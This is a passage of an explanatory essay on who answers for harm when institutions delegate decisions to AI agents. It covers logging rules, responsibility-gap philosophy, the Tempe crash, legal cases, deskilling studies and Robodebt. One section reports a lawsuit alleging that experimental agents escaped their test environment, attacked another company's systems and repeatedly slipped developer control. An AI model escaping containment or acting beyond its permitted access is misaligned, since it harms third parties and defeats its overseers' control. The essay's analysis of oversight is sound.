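No common standard yet covers all of this. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, is working on it. The IESG's *WG Review* (2026) contains a draft charter that would add authorisation for automated agents, including those that work across several organisations, to the OAuth group's work. According to IETF minutes from June (2026), a participant had counted 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months and called the number overwhelming. Many will probably disappear. Dissanayaka and Senarath's *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (2025), a draft on agents that act on behalf of users, expired in February 2026. In July the IETF declined a request for a session on auditing such delegation (Kuehlewind, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026).

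In the United States, NIST asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and link each action to a human authorisation. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has published a summary of the responses but is still seeking comments, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

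NIST notes that short-lived, narrowly limited credentials are available today, and any office can give its agent a separate account, so offices do not need to wait for the missing standards. Those standards matter mainly when an agent works across several organisations that record authority in different ways.

### What the AI Act requires

Under Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, track how the system performs after its sale, and monitor its operation. Articles 19 and 26 require the supplier and the organisation using the system to retain any logs they control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These requirements, like the oversight duties, will apply to the benefits office from December 2027 at the earliest.

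The Act specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must record the start and end times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the match. The Act has no such list for other high-risk systems, so the benefits office could probably comply without recording who granted the mandate or what Weber saw on his screen.

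Six months is also short. If the woman learns of the debt only when the office deducts money from her benefit eight months later, the log may already be gone. The office should keep the record until the time limits for appeals and lawsuits have passed. Storing it costs little, but it contains a lot of information about the woman and Weber.

### The privacy of reviewers

A record of which documents Weber opened, and for how long, is also a minute-by-minute account of his working day. Over a year it would show when he is tired, when he takes breaks and perhaps when he is ill. European data protection law allows an employer to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. In Germany, companies also need their works council's agreement before they introduce technology that can monitor employees' performance.

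Monitoring can also make the record less reliable. If managers rank reviewers by how long they spend on each file, some will leave documents open while they do something else. Even when reviewers don't inflate their times, the times are weak evidence of a careful review. Weber's 3 minutes and 50 seconds show that he had little time to check the wages, but ten minutes would not prove that he had read them.

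The office could reduce the intrusion by sealing each reviewer's viewing times and opening them only for a complaint, an appeal or a random audit, with a log of who opened them and why. Managers would get figures for the whole team. If 30% of approvals took less than a minute, the director would know there was a problem without knowing whose approvals they were. The office does not need to record keystrokes or film anyone's face. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest a protection for users that would also suit reviewers. The permanent log stores only a digital fingerprint of the sensitive content, and the content stays elsewhere under tighter control. An auditor can later use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody has altered the content.

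Sealed records make it harder to spot a single reviewer who approves everything unread, especially if the other reviewers are careful. The office could let an auditor outside the management line look for such patterns and speak to the reviewer first. This is slower than showing every team leader names and times, but team leaders can also use that information to punish reviewers who work slowly because they read the files.

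Reviewers can also use these records to defend themselves. If the office blames Weber for the €1,200 demand, he can show from the record that the agent's summary contained no date of birth and that he had nine minutes for the case. So he should be able to see his own entries without asking the manager who is accusing him.

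## Fixing who answers for harm

Suppose the benefits office has found that the woman with the €1,200 letter never owed the money. Someone has to explain to her what went wrong and cancel the debt. Someone has to refund what she paid, plus any interest on a loan she took out to pay it. She may also want anyone who behaved badly to take the blame, which could mean a reprimand, a dismissal or a prosecution.

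Different parties can be responsible for explaining a harm, paying for it and taking the blame. An insurer pays for crashes it did nothing to cause, and the head of a hospital explains the mistakes of surgeons she has never met. An office that doesn't separate these responsibilities will tend to conclude that if nobody is to blame, nobody has to explain or pay either. A good log records who did what, but it doesn't settle who owes what to the person harmed.

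### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name in 2004. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had control, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives.
2. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes its own behaviour. Its maker cannot predict what it will do, and its operator often cannot supervise it, because it is too fast or has more information than she does.
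3. So for some of the machine's actions, neither the maker nor the operator has enough control.
4. Society will not give up such machines.

He concludes that it will be unfair to hold anybody responsible for a growing number of harms. One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that it built the lift correctly, and that a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors.

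Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and an autonomous system will by design do things they did not predict. The commanding officer's orders influence the weapon but do not determine what it does. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow adds the premise that a war can be just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it, and concludes that using such weapons is unethical. Matthias, by contrast, wants morality and law to adapt to the machines.

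Both arguments are strongest when they concern blame. Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together, but he also describes a remote-controlled Mars vehicle that falls into a hole in a sandstorm through nobody's fault. He notes that society then shares the cost, for example through taxes and insurance, so covering a loss without blaming anyone is not new. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Matthias's argument mainly supports the first.

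It also fits the benefits office's agent imperfectly, because Matthias's hardest cases are systems that keep learning while in use, whereas the agent is a fixed release that the office can test before approving. The office can estimate how many mistakes the agent will make, though it still cannot predict each one.

### Three replies

One objection to the third premise, that nobody had enough control, is that somebody chose to use the machine. The director who approves the agent knows that about 4% of its proposed debts are wrong, and she could decide not to use it. Matthias dismisses this objection in a footnote because a statistic is no guarantee against particular errors. That seems too quick. Someone who sends 100,000 letters knowing that 4,000 are wrong has considerable control over those 4,000, even if she cannot say who will receive them. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability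 vacuum*, go further and argue that whatever a machine "decides" carries out objectives and permissions that people chose, and that calling the system autonomous draws attention away from those choices.

Sparrow accepts this reply for artillery, whose shells sometimes land off target, but not for weapons that choose their own targets. He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are not fully responsible for their actions or fully under their commanders' control. The comparison seems to weaken his case, since most people would hold a commander responsible for sending children into battle and for much of what followed. The reply is weaker for a director who tested her agent properly and limited it sensibly but still faced a disaster that nobody had reason to expect, because it is hard to blame her for taking a reasonable risk.

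Another reply is that many people share the responsibility. Sparrow considers the programmer, the officer and the machine one at a time and finds none of them responsible. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answers that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility among people at several levels. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, disputes the first premise, arguing that a person can be responsible without being at fault. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would be appalled if the driver said that it was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. If they took proper care, they can say so and escape blame, but they still owe an explanation.

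If a self-driving lorry hits someone, Kiener's test may cover its programmers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and user. He therefore sees an abundance of responsibility where others see a gap, though he admits that his argument is not conclusive. A practical problem also remains, because if ten people owe the victim an explanation, each can refer the victim to someone else. The argument also doesn't settle how much each should pay.

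A third reply is that someone can accept responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, agree with Sparrow that somebody must be responsible, but deny that this person needs to have caused the harm. A general or minister could publicly sign what they call a "blank check" for whatever autonomous weapons do, in exchange for the prestige of the office. This differs from scapegoating because the person consents. Champagne and Tonkens do not endorse using the weapons.

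The accountable owner named in the benefits office's mandate does something similar. The arrangement works well for answering and paying, because people can promise to do both. It works less well for blame, since agreeing to accept punishment does not make anyone guilty. The owner must also consent freely. A minister can turn down the post, but a team leader whose manager tells her to sign or lose her job has not freely agreed.

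The gap that remains after these replies is fairly small. It consists of harms that nobody could reasonably have expected from a system that people had carefully tested and restricted. Nobody deserves blame for those harms, but an institution can still explain them, correct them and pay compensation.

### The crash in Tempe

Institutions often blame the wrong person, or only one of several people responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe this problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly take the blame, protecting the technology and its maker, despite having had little control over what happened.

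On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. A few months earlier, the company had reduced the crew in each test car from two people to one.

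Vasquez was not watching the road. Investigators found that a television programme was streaming on her phone and that she looked up about a second before the crash. Her lawyers said she had been checking work messages on another phone. The board named her inattention as the probable cause. It also listed three failings by Uber as contributing factors: poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and failure to deal with their complacency.

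In March 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, on terms it did not disclose, and sold its self-driving business in December 2020.

The case fits Elish's idea only in part. Vasquez had a working brake, and an attentive driver would probably have avoided the collision, so some of the blame was hers. But Uber had assigned one person to watch a machine for hours while it worked correctly, and people are known to do that badly. Uber paid a settlement, but only Vasquez was prosecuted.

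Public offices risk making the same mistake. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, describes an "oversight fallacy", in which officials attach accountability to the visible outcome although the important choices were made earlier, in the system's objectives and data. The reviewer Jonas Weber approved the €1,200 demand, but he did not decide that the agent should match people by name and postcode, or that he should have nine minutes for each case.

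### What a court or legislature can do

The simplest legal answer is to treat the machine's words as the company's own. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia heard the case of a man whose grandmother had died. The airline's chatbot told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because its policy required him to apply before the flight. The tribunal found that Air Canada owed him a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It awarded him 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

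The passage quoted by Low (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, shows that the tribunal was summarizing Air Canada's position when it described the chatbot as a separate legal entity. Many accounts attribute that description to the airline. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, but had not explained why. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". Its decision does not bind other courts, and Moffatt won because the airline had been careless. He still did better than Joseph Pintarich, who could not hold the Australian tax office to its computer-generated letter.

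Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, passed as AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) says that no defendant was known to have won with this argument, so the law mainly prevents its future use. Industry groups feared that the law would also exclude evidence about what caused a harm, whether anyone could foresee it and who else was at fault, but the final text allows such evidence.

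Under AB 316, plaintiffs still have to prove their case. A supplier and an office can still blame each other, but neither can blame the machine. The law rules out the philosophical argument's conclusion that nobody is responsible because the machine acted alone, but it does not determine who is responsible.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further for some harms. It covers products, including AI and other software, that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that seems likely. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after the sale. Matthias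 treated that ability as a reason to excuse the manufacturer, but under the directive it can count against the manufacturer.

The directive does not help the woman with the €1,200 debt because it does not cover purely financial loss. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or private data, so a wrong refusal of a loan, a job or a benefit usually falls outside it. The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove but, as Medsker and Virmani note, has withdrawn it.

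Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals most directly with the problem of the crumple zone. Before a car can count as self-driving, a company must take responsibility for how it drives, as its "authorised self-driving entity". The person in the driver's seat is then immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, though she must still take over when it signals properly for her to do so, and she remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car injures someone while driving itself, a 2018 act makes the insurer pay first and lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault, so the victim does not have to wait for the insurer and the manufacturer to settle their dispute.

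The immunity would not have covered Vasquez, because it applies to cars that the authorities have approved to drive without someone watching, not to test cars with a safety driver. But the principle would be useful elsewhere. An institution should either give a person enough control to justify holding her responsible or stop holding her responsible.

British financial regulators also hold individual managers responsible. Since 2016 for banks, and 2019 for most other financial firms, each senior manager has had a written statement of their responsibilities. If something goes wrong in an area they are responsible for, the regulator can punish them if they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. When the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, up to 1.9 million of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million and, in 2023, fined its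 former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not properly checking whether the supplier was ready.

Holding the manager responsible for his own conduct is better than making him liable for whatever goes wrong, because he can defend himself by showing that he took care. It is also better than blaming the technician who pressed the button. However, it does not compensate the customers, so a separate rule must do that.

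### California's suit against OpenAI

A pending case may show how far a developer must answer for agents that escape its control. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which experimental agents escaped the company's test environment and attacked another company's systems. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. It asks the court to impose civil penalties and order the company to end the danger.

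The complaint's central claim is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably, removed their safeguards for testing, and missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. Matthias took unpredictability as a reason not to hold the maker responsible, whereas California argues that a company that knows its product is unpredictable needs to contain it more securely.

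Liability may depend heavily on how specific the foresight has to be. OpenAI probably could not have predicted an attack on this particular company, but it could much more easily have foreseen that agents skilled at hacking might break out of a weak enclosure. AB 316 leaves room for this dispute because it still lets defendants present evidence about foreseeability.

According to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That reply may help OpenAI if the court compares its precautions with those of other labs. But it hardly helps show that the harm was unforeseeable, since OpenAI could expect a danger that every lab had identified.

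Apart from blame and money, the two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI has answered for what happened. The complaint says the company responded to the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and shared information. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that Bonta rejects "the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines".

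No court has ruled on any of this. Whatever the outcome, the case will not settle how to divide responsibility between a supplier and a customer, because OpenAI developed, tested and ran the agents itself. California has named two OpenAI entities and unnamed others as defendants. Florida's June 2026 suit over the risks of ChatGPT also names the chief executive, Sam Altman, according to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026).

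### Roles inside the organisation

An institution can decide who answers for harm internally without waiting for the courts. The EU's code of practice asks developers of general-purpose AI models to assign four responsibilities, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as risk ownership, risk oversight, support and monitoring, and assurance. In the benefits office, the director, Eva Lindner, would own the risk and the ministry would oversee her. The team that plants test errors would do the monitoring, and an outside auditor would check that these arrangements work.

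The code also requires that these people get the staff, money, information and computing power they need, which matters as much as their titles. If Lindner must answer for every wrong debt but the ministry refuses to fund reviewers, she becomes a crumple zone too.

The office needs to settle what the supplier answers for before signing the contract, because it will have much less leverage if it first raises the subject after 600 bad matches. Santoro suggests that governments award contracts only to suppliers that demonstrate how their systems enforce the limits the government has set.

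### Who bears 2,560 wrong debts

The invented office tested its reviewers and found that about 2,560 wrong debts a year go uncorrected. At €1,200 each, they total €3,072,000. Reviewers approved 960 of these debts after a proper review. Suppose that the office sent the other 1,600 without a proper review, that every claimant paid, and that the office passed the money to the treasury, so any refund must come from its own budget.

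Under a last-signature rule, whoever approved a wrong demand pays for it, so nobody pays if nobody reviewed it. Under an agency-pays rule, the office refunds every wrong debt, even if nobody was at fault, and then recovers money from the supplier for errors the supplier caused. Suppose an investigation traces a quarter of the wrong debts, 640, to the supplier's faulty name matching.

| Who bears the loss | Last-signature rule | Agency-pays rule |
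|---|---|---|
| Ten reviewers | €1,152,000 | Nothing, but they explain their decisions |
| Accountable owner | Nothing | Nothing, but she answers for the total and may lose her post |
| Agency | Nothing | €2,304,000 |
| Supplier | Nothing | €768,000 |
| Claimants | €1,920,000 | Nothing |

The last-signature rule would cost each reviewer about €115,000 a year, nearly twice what the office spends to employ her. No sensible person would take the job, and anyone who did would reject any demand she doubted even slightly. The office would gain by reviewing less. If it stopped reviews, it would send out demands for all 4,000 wrong debts, and nobody would owe the claimants anything because nobody had signed them.

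The agency-pays rule gives the office a reason to fix whatever is cheapest. If reviewers had to record their own figure before seeing the agent's, and this raised the share of errors they catch from 60% to 68%, the office would send out 192 fewer wrong debts and save about €230,000 a year. The supplier would repair its matching if that cost less than the €768,000 it now has to pay.

An office that compensates people for only part of the harm it causes has too little financial reason to prevent it. Refunds alone would not persuade the office to hire more reviewers. The 24 additional officials needed to review every case would cost €1.44 million and, at the same 60% rate, would catch 960 more wrong debts, saving €1.15 million in refunds. Hiring them would save at least as much as it cost if each wrong debt cost the office €1,500 or more, which would require paying each claimant at least €300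 on top of the refund for interest, lost time and distress.

The rule also fails if the office pays only those who complain. At the appeal rates used earlier, about 246 of the 2,560 people would get their debts cancelled. The bill would fall to about €295,000, and most of the incentive would disappear. The office must therefore be required to look for other victims whenever it finds an error, and to refund them without being asked.

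Even then, the money comes from taxpayers, and a director may not mind much about spending it, so Lindner should have to explain the yearly total in public. She should lose her post if she ignored the test results, but not merely because the total is above zero. A reviewer should face discipline for approving files she deliberately left unread, but not for missing an error that the screen concealed. Similarly, under German law the state pays for harm that its officials wrongfully cause, and can recover the money from an official only for intent or gross negligence. But German law still requires an official to have been at fault before the state pays, so the invented rule is stricter.

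### Whether strict liability deters useful delegation

Making the agency pay without proof of fault is a form of strict liability. Critics object that it will discourage institutions from using AI that makes fewer mistakes than people do. This could happen if the benefits office had to pay for every error by the agent but only for careless errors by officials. The office might well go back to officials, even though they would get 7% of debts wrong and the agent only 4%.

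The remedy is to apply the same rule to the officials and the agent. Before any corrections, the officials' errors would then cost the office €8.4 million a year and the agent's €4.8 million, so strict liability would favour the agent. The €4.8 million is only 4% of the €120 million in proposed debts. An institution that cannot afford to pay for its mistakes at that rate probably should not make decisions this way.

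The objection is more persuasive for suppliers that earn little from a risky use. In the early 1990s, after a manufacturer of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients whose implants had failed sued DuPont, which had supplied a small amount of raw material for each one. DuPont and other companies then stopped selling materials for permanent implants. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo later found that new implant patents fell sharply. In 1998, Congress largely exempted such suppliers from liability. The study counts patents, so it cannot show how many of the missing implants would have helped patients. But the episode is a good reason to make the institution that uses an AI system pay first, and to limit the supplier's share to faults it could have prevented.

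Strict liability can also deter good uses of AI when the benefits go to other people. A hospital that adopts a better diagnostic system pays for the patients it harms but receives nothing for the deaths it prevents, so it may reject a system that would save lives overall. In such cases a compensation fund may work better. The United States created one for vaccine injuries in 1986, when manufacturers were leaving the market, and finances it with a tax on each dose. Injured people can get money without proving that anyone was careless. But a manufacturer whose vaccine causes more injuries does not pay a higher tax, so a similar fund for AI would have to charge more for systems with worse records, or rely on regulators to keep those systems out of use.

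## Noticing loss of control and withdrawing the delegation

Having to pay for mistakes gives the benefits office a reason to keep checking its agent, but after a few years the office may no longer be able to. A delegation that was sound when the director signed the mandate can become unsound without anyone breaking a rule.

### How a sound delegation decays

Updates and default settings can widen the agent's powers, while reviewers get out of practice and the office stops replacing those who retire. Each change saves time or money, but together they can leave the office unable to manage without the agent.

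Suppose an official needs two hours to work out an overpayment from the original records. If the office switched the agent off, its 100,000 cases a year would take 200,000 hours, the work of 134 officials. Its ten reviewers could handle only 7,500 of those cases. Hiring another 124 officials at €60,000 each would cost about €7.4 million, which is not much compared with €120 million in proposed debts. But the office would have to find and train them first, and the people who could have trained them may have left.

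This affects how many errors the director will tolerate. In the first year, when most of the old staff are still there, she might withdraw the agent if its error rate rose above experienced officials' rate of 7%. Three years later she might accept 12%, because withdrawing the agent would leave a backlog of 92,500 cases. She can still withdraw the permission at any time, but that right is now of little practical use.

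### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains why people who watch an automatic system are often unable to take over from it. Her examples come mainly from industrial plants, with a few from aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires skills that the operator no longer practises. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overcorrects and makes it swing back and forth. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. He also has to take over when something has already gone wrong and the usual actions may not work, which requires more skill than normal operation.

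Knowledge also fades when people rarely use it. People learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. Mitchell and colleagues see the same danger with AI agents, because people who use them while learning a task may never acquire the skills they need to oversee it.

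Watching is also difficult, because even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Some plants make operators keep a log to stay alert, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

She recommended letting operators run the process by hand for a short time each shift. "If this suggestion is laughable", she wrote, the plant must provide practice on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training should teach general ways of solving problems. Her last irony is that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

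Unlike a chemical plant, a benefits office can usually stop sending letters and take a few days to think. But the argument about knowledge still applies fully to it.

### The colonoscopy study

There is little direct evidence that working with AI makes professionals worse at working without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the research on doctors, found only one study that had measured this. That study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

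The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it.

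The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for three months, so something else may have changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, including those that used AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that the heavier workload could explain the lower detection rate. He also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

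Two other results in the paper support some caution. With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, fewer than they had found alone a few months earlier. That difference may be due to chance, but something in the second period could also have lowered detection on all days. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed. However, the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

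In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a milder interpretation. They argued that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts. They considered this unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the tool is unavailable or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials.

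Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no lasting loss in a later trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before the doctors had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

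| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only statistically significant change was the improvement among less experienced doctors while they used AI. The trial had no comparison group, and some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

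Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once people stop using the tool. If so, an office that switches off its agent should expect its worst results in the first weeks. But neither study followed people who had learned their job with AI from the start, and Bainbridge's argument is mainly about such people.

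### Signs to watch

The benefits office can watch for decay with measurements it mostly makes already. The figures below are invented.

| Sign | Example | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch fewer planted errors | 50%, down from 60% in the previous test | Lower the agent's daily limit to give reviewers more time, and find out which errors they miss |
| Reviews get shorter | The median falls from 28 minutes to 15 | Investigate a random sample of approved demands from scratch |
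| The agent acts outside its mandate | It stops one claimant's benefit | Suspend it the same day and remove the access it used |
| More claimants win appeals | 40 a month, up from 20 | Look for a common cause and reopen similar cases that nobody appealed |
| Officials fail a manual drill | They get 15% of debts wrong without the agent, up from 7% | Schedule more work without the agent, and do not renew the mandate until results recover |

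These signs differ in how much evidence the office needs before acting on them. A single action outside the mandate is enough reason to stop the agent, because it proves that a limit has failed. With 200 planted errors in each test, chance can easily produce a fall in the detection rate from 60% to 55%, but only rarely a fall to 50%. Shorter reviews may mean that the cases have become easier, so the office should check the decisions before it blames anyone. Appeals come months after the mistake, and a low number proves little because few people appeal.

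For a manual drill, reviewers could spend one day a month working without the agent on closed cases for which senior officials have established the correct debt. Ten reviewers would finish about 30 cases in a day. That is too few to distinguish an error rate of 7% from one of 15%, since the first would produce about two mistakes and the second four or five. Over six months, those rates would produce about 13 and 27 mistakes, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. The drills would take 720 hours a year, or about 5% of the reviewers' time.

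Van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods of work without AI, and measuring performance with and without it separately. A combined figure can hide that reviewers are getting worse, because improvements in the agent can keep the total number of wrong debts the same. Bainbridge described a similar problem in plants where automatic control kept correcting for a fault until it was too late to fix, and concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously.

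The director should set the thresholds and responses before she sees the results, because once there is a backlog, she will be tempted to find a harmless explanation for any figure.

### Expiry, withdrawal and fallback

The office's mandate ends on 31 January 2028. That date has an effect only if the agent's access ends then too, so that the agent stops unless someone acts to keep it running. To renew the mandate, the director should need recent results for each sign in the table, a list of all changes to the agent's access, and a successful drill. A missing result should count against renewal.

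An expiry date on the delegation does little if the office has no alternative to the agent. On 30 January, a director with ten reviewers and 100,000 cases will accept almost any renewal terms. The office should run its main drill in the autumn, while there is still time to train people. An option between full renewal and none also helps, such as three more months at 50 demands a day.

Withdrawal can proceed in stages:

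1. The agent stops drafting demands, and the office holds back approved letters that are still in their 48-hour waiting period.
2. The office removes the agent's access to its records and systems, including any permissions the agent has passed to other agents. It keeps the logs.
3. It suspends collection of earlier debts that may contain the same fault, and tells the people concerned.
4. Officials handle urgent cases by hand while the others wait.
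5. If the agent returns, it does so under a new mandate, first on closed cases and then with a low daily limit.

This order works because pausing new demands for a few weeks harms hardly anyone. If the agent paid out benefits, the office would need another way to pay claimants before switching it off, or they would miss their rent. Bainbridge made the same distinction between a plant that operators can shut down and an aircraft in flight, which somebody has to keep stable.

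Withdrawing a delegation is harder when other organisations' agents are involved. According to Reid and colleagues, an organisation can control a group of agents on its own only if it governs all of them. If employers' software automatically deducts debts from wages when it receives a demand, switching off the office's agent will not stop the deductions. The office should agree with employers in advance on how to recall a demand.

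A fallback can cover only part of the agent's work. Over three months, 25,000 cases would arrive. Suppose a tenth of them are urgent because the office is still overpaying the claimant every month. At two hours each, these 2,500 cases take 5,000 hours. The ten reviewers have 3,750 hours in that time if they do nothing else, so the office needs four more trained officials it can borrow from other departments, and they should take part in the drills. The remaining 22,500 cases, worth €27 million, would have to wait, but the office could still collect most of that money later.

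### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for more than four years while nearly every warning sign was visible. It used simple automation, not AI. The software compared two records and did a division, so its failures came from what people decided to do with it. A more intelligent system used in the same way could have caused the same harm.

From July 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the income that benefit recipients had reported with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed, the department asked recipients to explain online. If they did not reply or could not explain the difference, the system divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights under review and treated the result as their income for each fortnight, according to passages of the Royal Commission's report quoted by Self-Employed Australia.

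Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, so this "income averaging" could produce a debt that the person did not owe. An invented student, for example, receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits from July to December, when she has no earnings. In January she starts a job, gives up the benefit and earns A$2,000 a fortnight until the tax year ends in June. In this simplified example, recipients can earn A$400 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and they lose 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that.

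| | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Benefit received per fortnight | A$500 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Supposed overpayment per fortnight | A$300 | A$0 |

She followed every rule and owes nothing, but averaging produces a debt of 13 × A$300 = A$3,900. The method is accurate for someone who earns the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, who analysed it for the Royal Commission, wrote in Austaxpolicy that it was especially unlikely to be accurate for people without regular full-time work and for students, whose academic year doesn't coincide with the tax year.

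The scheme fails all five questions about a delegation:

| Failure | Question |
|---|---|
| The software decided on debts without evidence of what people had earned in each fortnight | Was the decision open to delegation? |
| No law permitted debts based only on averages | Was it properly delegated and bounded? |
| Officials no longer investigated discrepancies before the department claimed the money | Can a competent person control it? |
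| Recipients had to disprove the debt, and silence counted against them | Can people refuse? |
| The department lost individual cases but kept the method | Who answers? |

In late 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that averaging in this way was inconsistent with social security law. The proposal to Cabinet nevertheless said that no new legislation was needed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, and that ministers receive any legal advice on this point with the proposal.

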